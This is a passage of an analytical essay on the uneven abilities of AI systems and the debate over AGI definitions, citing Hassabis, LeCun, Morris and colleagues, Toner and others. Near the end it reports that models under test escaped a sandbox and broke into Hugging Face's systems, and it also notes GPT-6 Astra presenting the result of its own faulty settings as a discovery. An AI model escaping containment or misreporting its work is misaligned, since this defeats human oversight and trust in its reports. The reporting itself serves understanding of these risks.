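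Shu and Wei acknowledge that improving one ability can improve another. They measure this by whether the adjustments that improve one point in the same direction as those that improve the other. The general factor in benchmark scores may be a sign that the adjustments for many abilities share a direction, which would make the trade-off milder.

A second theorem, meant to show that unequal shares must produce unequal improvements, does not hold as stated. Suppose mathematics gets 8 units and improves by 0.25 for each, while planning gets 2 units and improves by 1 for each. Both improve by 2, which satisfies the theorem's assumptions but contradicts its conclusion that the improvements must differ. In the proof, Shu and Wei wrongly treat a minimum for each improvement as a minimum for the difference between them. Concentrated training may well make models uneven in practice, but they have not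 proved that it must.

Nor have they tested it on a real model. Their only example is a simple linear system with two abilities, one of which lies close to the direction in which training mostly moves. They do offer predictions that a lab could check:

- An imbalance early in training should predict later unevenness better than the model's size does.
- Larger models should remain uneven if the training goal stays narrow.
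- Adding a goal for a neglected ability, such as planning, should revive it.
- Penalising concentration should even out the abilities, possibly at the expense of the strongest.
- Evening them out should cost less when the abilities help one another.

Before testing any of these predictions, researchers would have to decide what counts as an ability, and a different list of abilities would give different shares. Shu and Wei accept this. The third prediction is also too easy to pass, since almost everyone expects a model to get better at what developers train it to do. The first is the most informative, because Karpathy's looser account does not imply it.

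### What would make models more even

The theories disagree most about which kinds of progress should help:

| Explanation | Larger models | Broader training | Tools | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | Help a little, if they learn more spellings | Helps with spelling | Help, if the model uses them | The same errors in models that receive single letters |
| Checkable rewards and labs' choices | Leave neglected subjects behind | Helps, one subject at a time | Help where labs train their use | Strengths that do not follow the training exercises |
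| Unrecorded thinking | Manage longer tasks but recover from errors no better | Helps only if it conveys how people think | Help only if the model notices that it needs them | Ordinary training that produces good self-monitoring |
| Gaps between known answers | Shrink all errors in proportion | Helps most in the widest gaps | Help where they fill a gap | Worst errors that shrink much faster than the average |
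| A fixed training budget | Stay uneven if the goal is narrow | Helps, perhaps at a cost to the strongest abilities | Not covered | Early imbalance that does not predict later unevenness |

None of the theories implies that growth alone will even out models' abilities, and only Mineault and colleagues' theory requires a kind of data that labs do not already use on a large scale. The evidence on tools somewhat supports their theory. Running code could not help a model that had misread a school problem, and in the chess application the model did not use the right library. A lab could answer that it simply had not trained the model to use that library.

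Hassabis's plan to fix each fault and then see what is left is compatible with most of the theories in the table. If little is left, tokenisation and Karpathy's account would explain most of the unevenness. If models still cannot tell when they are wrong, what is left would look like Mineault and colleagues' "dark matter". Hassabis said in April that one or two tweaks might be enough. That would work only if the gaps share a small number of causes, because so few tweaks could not repair thousands of unrelated gaps.

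Whether a fix also works on other problems is therefore more informative than the fix itself. The fix for "strawberry" did not work on slight variations of the question, which suggests that developers had not fixed the underlying cause. If self-checking improved, errors in chess, arithmetic and research should all become rarer at about the same time.

### Combining uneven models

Users may not have to wait for models with even abilities if different models have different weaknesses. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, from May 2026, makes this argument using a test of 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model proposed ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of acceptable ideas. The researchers, from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, tested 30 versions of 19 models.

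The stronger models were more uneven, producing many ideas on some questions and very few on others, while weak models produced few on every question. Strengths also varied by field. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and less well in nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics.

The researchers then combined models in several ways. One system sent each question to the model that had scored highest in the question's field. It equalled or beat the best single model in every field, but this was almost bound to happen, because the researchers had chosen the model for each field by its score on the same questions. A fair test would use one set of questions to choose the models and another to score the system.

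An experiment in which models took turns provides better evidence. Five strong models added ideas to a shared list that all of them could read, and together they outscored any one of them. The best system asked all five for an idea at every step and had another model pick the most promising. Some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts, since it had five ideas to choose from each time and was not compared with five copies of the strongest model working in the same way.

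Diversity alone did not help. A group made up of the best model from each of five companies did worse than the strongest single model, apparently because some members were too weak. The scores measure how many distinct ideas a model can produce, as judged largely by another AI model, not whether any of the ideas would work in a laboratory.

Combining models can fill a gap in their abilities only if at least one of them can do what the others can't. The six systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled were all weak at tracking objects and reasoning about how to use them. Four chatbots recommended walking to the car wash, so combining those four would still have produced the wrong answer.

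## Whether a general intelligence must be consistent

Hassabis used elementary mistakes as evidence that AI had not yet reached AGI. He never laid the argument out formally, but his New Delhi remarks and his conversation with Manyika supply all its parts:

1. AGI is a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind.
2. The human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so nobody can be sure that a system is general until it matches everything the brain can do.
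3. A human mathematician who can solve hard problems does not fail at elementary ones when someone words them differently.
4. Today's AI systems sometimes do.
5. Today's AI systems are therefore not AGI.

The rewording and counting experiments support the claim about AI, although the better models seldom failed on clearly worded school problems. The conclusion also assumes that having a capability means exercising it reliably. Without that assumption, a model that gets a sum right in nine wordings out of ten can do the sum, in one ordinary sense of "can", and its failure on the tenth doesn't reveal a missing capability. People use the word in both senses, since they would say that a child who gets nine sums out of ten right can add, but not that a pilot who lands safely nine times out of ten can fly.

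Hassabis thinks a general intelligence must be consistent. After OpenAI had called GPT-5 "PhD-level", Analytics India Magazine quoted him as saying that simple mistakes in counting and high-school maths "shouldn't be possible for a true AGI system". No person meets that standard if it is taken literally, because everyone sometimes makes such mistakes.

### Why he measures AI against the brain

One of Hassabis's two reasons for his definition in *Dædalus* is that the brain is the only general intelligence anyone has seen. He finds it remarkable that minds that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the scientific method and build telescopes and jets. This is a good reason to be cautious about announcing AGI, but it doesn't show that a general system has to match the brain at everything. Birds proved that flight was possible, but an aeroplane can fly without being able to do everything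 a bird can.

His other reason comes from the theory of computing. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by fixed rules. Alan Turing conjectured that such a machine could carry out any algorithm, given unlimited time and memory. Hassabis regards the brain as a biological approximation of a Turing machine, which would mean that the brain could in theory learn anything computable.

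He accepts that real brains fall short of this because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single method of learning works best on every problem. Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to predict the third. The rule "repeat the last digit" is right for four of the eight possible sequences (000, 011, 100 and 111), and the opposite rule is right for the other four. No rule can get more than four right, so a program can do better than chance only if some sequences are more common than others and its rule suits the common ones. Any finite mind therefore has to specialise to some degree. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis says that what matters is the brain's potential to learn almost anything, especially with the help of tools.

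Hassabis's Turing-machine argument is about what a system could learn with enough time, memory and data, while his complaint in New Delhi was about what trained systems actually do. The argument therefore does not support his claim that current AI is not general. He has also said that AI foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses, including language models) are, like brains, approximate Turing machines. If that is enough for generality, Gemini is already general. His case that it is not general has to rest on the comparison with how people perform.

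### Could a person pass his tests?

Hassabis proposed an informal test in August 2025. According to The Hans India, he said it shouldn't be so easy for "the average person to just find a trivial flaw" in a system. He described a much harder version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025. Developers would try the system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that people can do, then give a few hundred of the world's leading experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. If the experts found none, he thought one could be fairly confident that the system was general.

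The result of the test depends on what counts as a flaw. If 300 experts each asked 50 questions a day for 30 days, they would ask 450,000 questions. A system that made one silly mistake in every 10,000 answers would make about 45 mistakes and fail, although it would probably be more careful than any of the experts. The test makes more sense if a flaw means a kind of question the system repeatedly gets wrong and people don't, such as counting when the separator changes, rather than a single wrong sum.

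Fridman objected that people have obvious limits too, and that experts would soon take a system's abilities for granted and focus on a weakness. He suggested looking instead for one astonishing achievement, like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which surprised Go players. Hassabis wanted both kinds of evidence. His favourite achievement would be a system rediscovering Einstein's physics using only the science known at a past date. He told Fridman 1900, and in *Dædalus* he chose 1910, with general relativity as the target. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 程 (2026) describes a version in which the system's knowledge stops before 1901 and the target is Einstein's 1905 papers. Hassabis also suggested asking a system to invent a game as elegant as Go.

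Almost nobody could do any of these things. Hassabis compares AI's creativity with the greatest achievements of the whole species, but its consistency with that of one competent mathematician. No individual has every ability that some human has shown, so a system that met both standards would be far more capable than any person. That may be a reasonable goal, but failing to reach it would not show that a system was less general than a human being. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by defining AGI as a match for one well-educated adult and explicitly excluding a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know, so their AGI would not have to discover relativity.

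### How experts slip

Mathematicians do make elementary mistakes, so the comparison with AI has to be about how often they make them, what kind they make, or whether they notice.

People probably no longer make fewer errors than models on school maths problems. Several models from 2025 and early 2026 scored between 97% and 100%, and a mathematician working quickly through a thousand such problems by hand might well do no better. A patient person with a pencil is still much more accurate than the models at counting long rows of letters.

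People and AI models differ more clearly in the kind of mistakes they make. People tend to slip when a calculation is long, when they are tired, or when a wrong answer is tempting. Wording can also mislead them. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people immediately say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Still, it is hard to imagine a person who, like Claude Sonnet 4.6, can count 370 letters separated by commas but loses track after 42 when the separators are section signs.

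Jaggedness makes AI unlike people, but not necessarily less general. Morris and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed the jaggedness index, call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". They argue that AI seems jagged to us insofar as its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. If machines were the standard, a person who can prove a deep theorem but needs a pencil to multiply 127 by 82 would seem very odd.

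If current AI has a real deficiency, it is most likely in noticing its own mistakes. A mathematician who said the ball costs 10 cents would find the mistake on checking, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. AI systems are often worse at this. Claude Code kept composing invalid chess puzzles after researchers had repeatedly told it that they were invalid, and GPT-6 Astra presented the result of its own faulty settings as a discovery. Finding and correcting one's own mistakes is also plausibly a cognitive capability itself, so if AI lacks it, Hassabis's conclusion follows from his definition without the extra assumption about reliability.

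Nobody has yet properly compared how mathematicians and leading models handle elementary questions. Researchers could give both the same questions in several wordings, ask them to check their answers, and record how many mistakes each made, how much these depended on the wording, and how many each corrected. Until someone does this, the claim about mathematicians rests on everyday experience. It is probably right about how well they notice their mistakes, but less certainly right about how often they make them.

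### A gap of its own or a symptom

Hassabis has described consistency both as a requirement for general intelligence and as a sign of it. In *Dædalus* he listed problems with "reasoning, memory, and consistency" and said that developers would have to solve all of them. In a December podcast transcribed by Versolexis, he called consistency "one of the things that you would expect from a general intelligence". That would also be true if inconsistency were only a symptom of something else.

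The lack of continual learning is one possible underlying cause. A person who learns to ignore section signs when counting can remember this next time, but a released model will make the same mistake with its next user. Hendrycks and colleagues include a very similar ability, applying a user's corrections "consistently and unprompted over time", among those a system needs to store long-term memories. GPT-5 scored zero for the whole long-term memory domain.

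Learning can stop a mistake from recurring, but it can't explain why the mistake happened in the first place. People with severe amnesia, who form almost no new memories, can often still do the arithmetic they learned before their illness, and they don't get a sum wrong because someone has changed the names in it. A pocket calculator is also perfectly consistent without learning anything. Consistency and continual learning can therefore exist without each other, so a developer who solved one would not automatically have solved the other.

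Poor self-monitoring is a better candidate for the cause of inconsistency, since it could explain both a guess on an ambiguous sum and a chess blunder. If it is the cause, inconsistency is not a separate obstacle to AGI, and fixing the monitoring would also reduce such errors.

If consistency is itself a requirement for general intelligence, a model that stops making elementary mistakes has met it, however its developers achieved this. But if inconsistency is a symptom of missing abilities, developers could hide it without fixing the cause by training a model on the questions people like to ask, as some apparently did with "strawberry". Hendrycks and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this because it tests for the missing abilities directly. Like other profiles of ability, though, it can miss inconsistent answers to reworded questions.

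### A floor with peaks above it

Hassabis said that a general intelligence shouldn't be jagged, but Morris and colleagues, speaking for themselves and not for the company, had already written that the frontier of AI capabilities "is, and will likely remain, jagged". They proposed treating AGI as a minimum level of ability that a system reaches in every area and exceeds in some, rather than concluding that AGI was impossible.

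Suppose an average person scores 60 on each of three tests. A system that scores 65, 70 and 99 is very uneven, but it outscores the person on every test. A system that scores 99, 99 and 40 has a higher average than the first system, but it scores below the person on one test. On this view, only the first system could be AGI.

Hassabis could accept most of this. His examples are all of AI doing worse than people at something, and he has never objected to a system being exceptionally good at mathematics. When he asks for consistency "across the board" to cover the range of human abilities, he is asking for a high minimum level of ability. On unevenness across tasks, he therefore disagrees with his own staff less than the two statements suggest.

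Inconsistency under rewording is harder to fit in, because a model's floor depends on how one measures it. A model might solve 95% of school arithmetic problems on average, but only 60% in the wording that suits it least. A researcher who averages over wordings would put its floor in arithmetic at 95%, while Hassabis, who cares about the worst wording, would put it at 60%. Morris and colleagues use average scores and don't address this difference.

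Morris and colleagues' prediction that jaggedness will last is also less secure than their definition. They describe jaggedness as a structural property of current architectures and scaling methods, and cite research from as early as 2013 that found blind spots in neural networks, but this evidence covers only the systems that researchers have studied. They also say that a sufficiently advanced AGI might teach itself whatever it was bad at, and so stop being jagged.

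### LeCun's objection

LeCun rejects the idea of a general intelligence. In December 2025 he told the podcast The Information Bottleneck that the concept was "complete BS", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He gave the example of chess, at which he said "we suck" because people lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves as a computer does.

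Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He conceded that any finite system must specialise, but argued that the brain could in principle learn anything computable. On the chess example, he said it was amazing that people could invent the game at all, even if Magnus Carlsen may not play it perfectly.

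LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and take Hassabis's general intelligence to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They say that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

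A task that takes ten yes-or-no facts and returns a yes or a no must assign an answer to each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of facts, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different tasks of this kind, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of them follow no rule simpler than the full list of answers. A determined person could memorise one list of 1,024 answers, but with a hundred facts the list would have more than 10³⁰ entries, and no human could learn it. Hassabis is right that an ideal brain with endless time and memory could learn such a list, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right that real brains can't.

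Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise Hassabis's definition directly, saying that a useful definition of AGI has to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. In their view, a goal based on human cognitive tasks is inconsistent, because it is called general but leaves out both what people can't do and physical tasks such as walking. This is mainly an objection to the word "general". If Hassabis called his goal "human-level cognitive breadth", his argument about elementary mathematics would be unchanged. Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of quibbling, and answer that a poor name can lead a whole field to aim too narrowly at imitating people.

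Their own goal is *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and can also fill gaps in what people can do. They would judge it by how quickly it learns a new task. Under Hassabis's definition, an elementary mistake counts against a system as soon as someone finds it, whereas they would ask how much practice the system needs before it stops making that mistake. A model that never learns from its users would do badly on this measure too, so LeCun's objection to Hassabis's vocabulary is no real defence of current AI.

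The two men agree more than their quarrel suggests, although the press has sometimes exaggerated their agreement too. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that both had said at Davos that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis did say that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, but in *Dædalus* he said he had "no doubt" that foundation models would form the backbone of any future AGI.

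### Claims that AGI has arrived

Others think the argument is out of date because AGI already exists. "We believe that AGI is already here," Ghodsi told a Databricks conference in June, adding that AI was "plenty smart", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He expected people to look back in a few years and say that AGI was created at about this time, and "it might be about this model".

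The Australian magazine Information Age collected reactions. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra couldn't. This resembles Hassabis's test, with an eight-year-old in place of the average person. Walsh also said that OpenAI had to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he thought it was "sort of" here.

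By September, Astra had done so well on ARC-AGI-3 that Brockman declared the test saturated. Leading models had scored under 1% on it in March, so one of the largest known gaps in AI's abilities had closed within six months. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Information Age, defines AGI as a system that works autonomously and outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". The word "most" makes this definition very different from Hassabis's. A system could meet OpenAI's standard and still be unable to count a row of letters, as long as few employers need that skill. Under this definition, inconsistency matters only to the extent that it harms the system's work.

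Four academics, led by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, made a more careful case in *Nature* in February. They argue that people accept one another as intelligent without a single decisive test, and that the same should go for machines. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the middle one requires achievements such as Olympiad gold and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, but they don't insist on it because few people ever make them. They conclude that leading language models have passed the lower two. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that this follows "by reasonable standards" once one avoids biases in favour of human beings.

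Chen and his co-authors count Olympiad gold as evidence for general intelligence, while Hassabis uses the same medal to show how strange the elementary mistakes are. They can agree on every test result and still reach different conclusions, because they differ on how much a failure should count against a success. An examiner who sees a brilliant proof followed by a wrong sum can assume that a human candidate merely slipped. If Karpathy is right about training, she can't assume this of an AI system. This favours Hassabis's caution, but someone who uses "AGI" to mean only a system about as broadly capable as an educated person could still reasonably say that it arrived in 2026.

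Hassabis did not change his definition in response to Astra. In October, 澎湃新闻 still reported the same definition, and 程 wrote that Hassabis regarded the race for higher scores on fixed benchmarks as narrow optimisation.

### Change and harm before AGI

A system can be important without being consistent, as Hassabis accepts. In May he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that society should treat the coming wave of AI agents as a practice run for AGI.

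Morris and colleagues argue that very uneven systems could transform parts of the economy long before any system performs well at everything. But they add that a system with bad enough memory or planning will not be very useful even if it is brilliant at mathematics, so its weakest abilities must reach some minimum before its strongest ones matter. They also hypothesize that unevenness affects who loses work. In their view, an uneven system leaves gaps for people to fill and may make their skills more valuable, while a more even one might have little effect until it became cheaper than human labour, and then replace people quickly.

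One danger they describe is the "Golem Problem", named after the clay figure of Jewish legend that obeys orders without understanding them. A system might be superhuman at coding or science but lack the common sense to foresee the effects of its actions. It could cause an accident while pursuing a narrow goal, or give a malicious user a powerful tool.

The same weaknesses can offer some protection. Morris and colleagues point out that a specialized system without broad competence can't carry out a complicated plan alone. An attack on a power grid, for example, would take planning, knowledge of the target, and skill at breaking into computers. A system that is bad at one of these depends on people, who can supervise and stop it. Improvement in a system's weakest skills could therefore be more worrying than further improvement in its strongest. But this dependence mainly guards against a system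 escaping human control. It does much less to prevent misuse, because a criminal can supply the planning that the system lacks.

Events in 2026 suggest that the protection is already limited, because a model can break into a company's systems whether or not it counts as AGI. Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed its release for more safety testing. In July the company had disclosed that models under test had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

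Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that this mixture of strength and weakness could last. In a talk she gave in October 2025, which Toner published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, she offered four reasons:

- Some work is hard to check, as in Karpathy's account. Toner's examples include business strategy and planning a child's summer.
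- A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model. A colleague of Toner's who manages grants relies on clumsy websites, outdated guidance and knowing whom to ask.
- Scientists use AI among people who want it to work, while soldiers and online shops face opponents who try to trick it.
- Some work is physical, and even mental work can draw on physical experience. Toner doubted that an AI could soon match the advice of a laboratory scientist with decades of tinkering behind him.

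Only the first of these is mainly about how developers train a model. An AGI that fully met Hassabis's definition would still lack the grant manager's contacts on its first day, and would still face hackers. Its usefulness could therefore remain uneven even if its cognitive abilities were consistent, so Toner and Hassabis could both be right.

Toner expects a turbulent transition, which she compares to hot and cold fluids mixing in a box. The temperature will even out eventually, but until then the fluid is full of swirls, and what happens to any one molecule depends heavily on which swirl it is in. She argues that the order in which AI acquires abilities will likewise determine who gains and loses power along the way. She acknowledges the obvious reply, that AI will soon automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses, and doesn't claim that it is wrong.

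Toner wants people to start working now on using AI to defend computers and check other AI systems. Safety researchers could wait for better models to help them if all of AI's abilities improved together. But if progress stays uneven, models might become excellent at attacking computers while remaining poor at these protective tasks.
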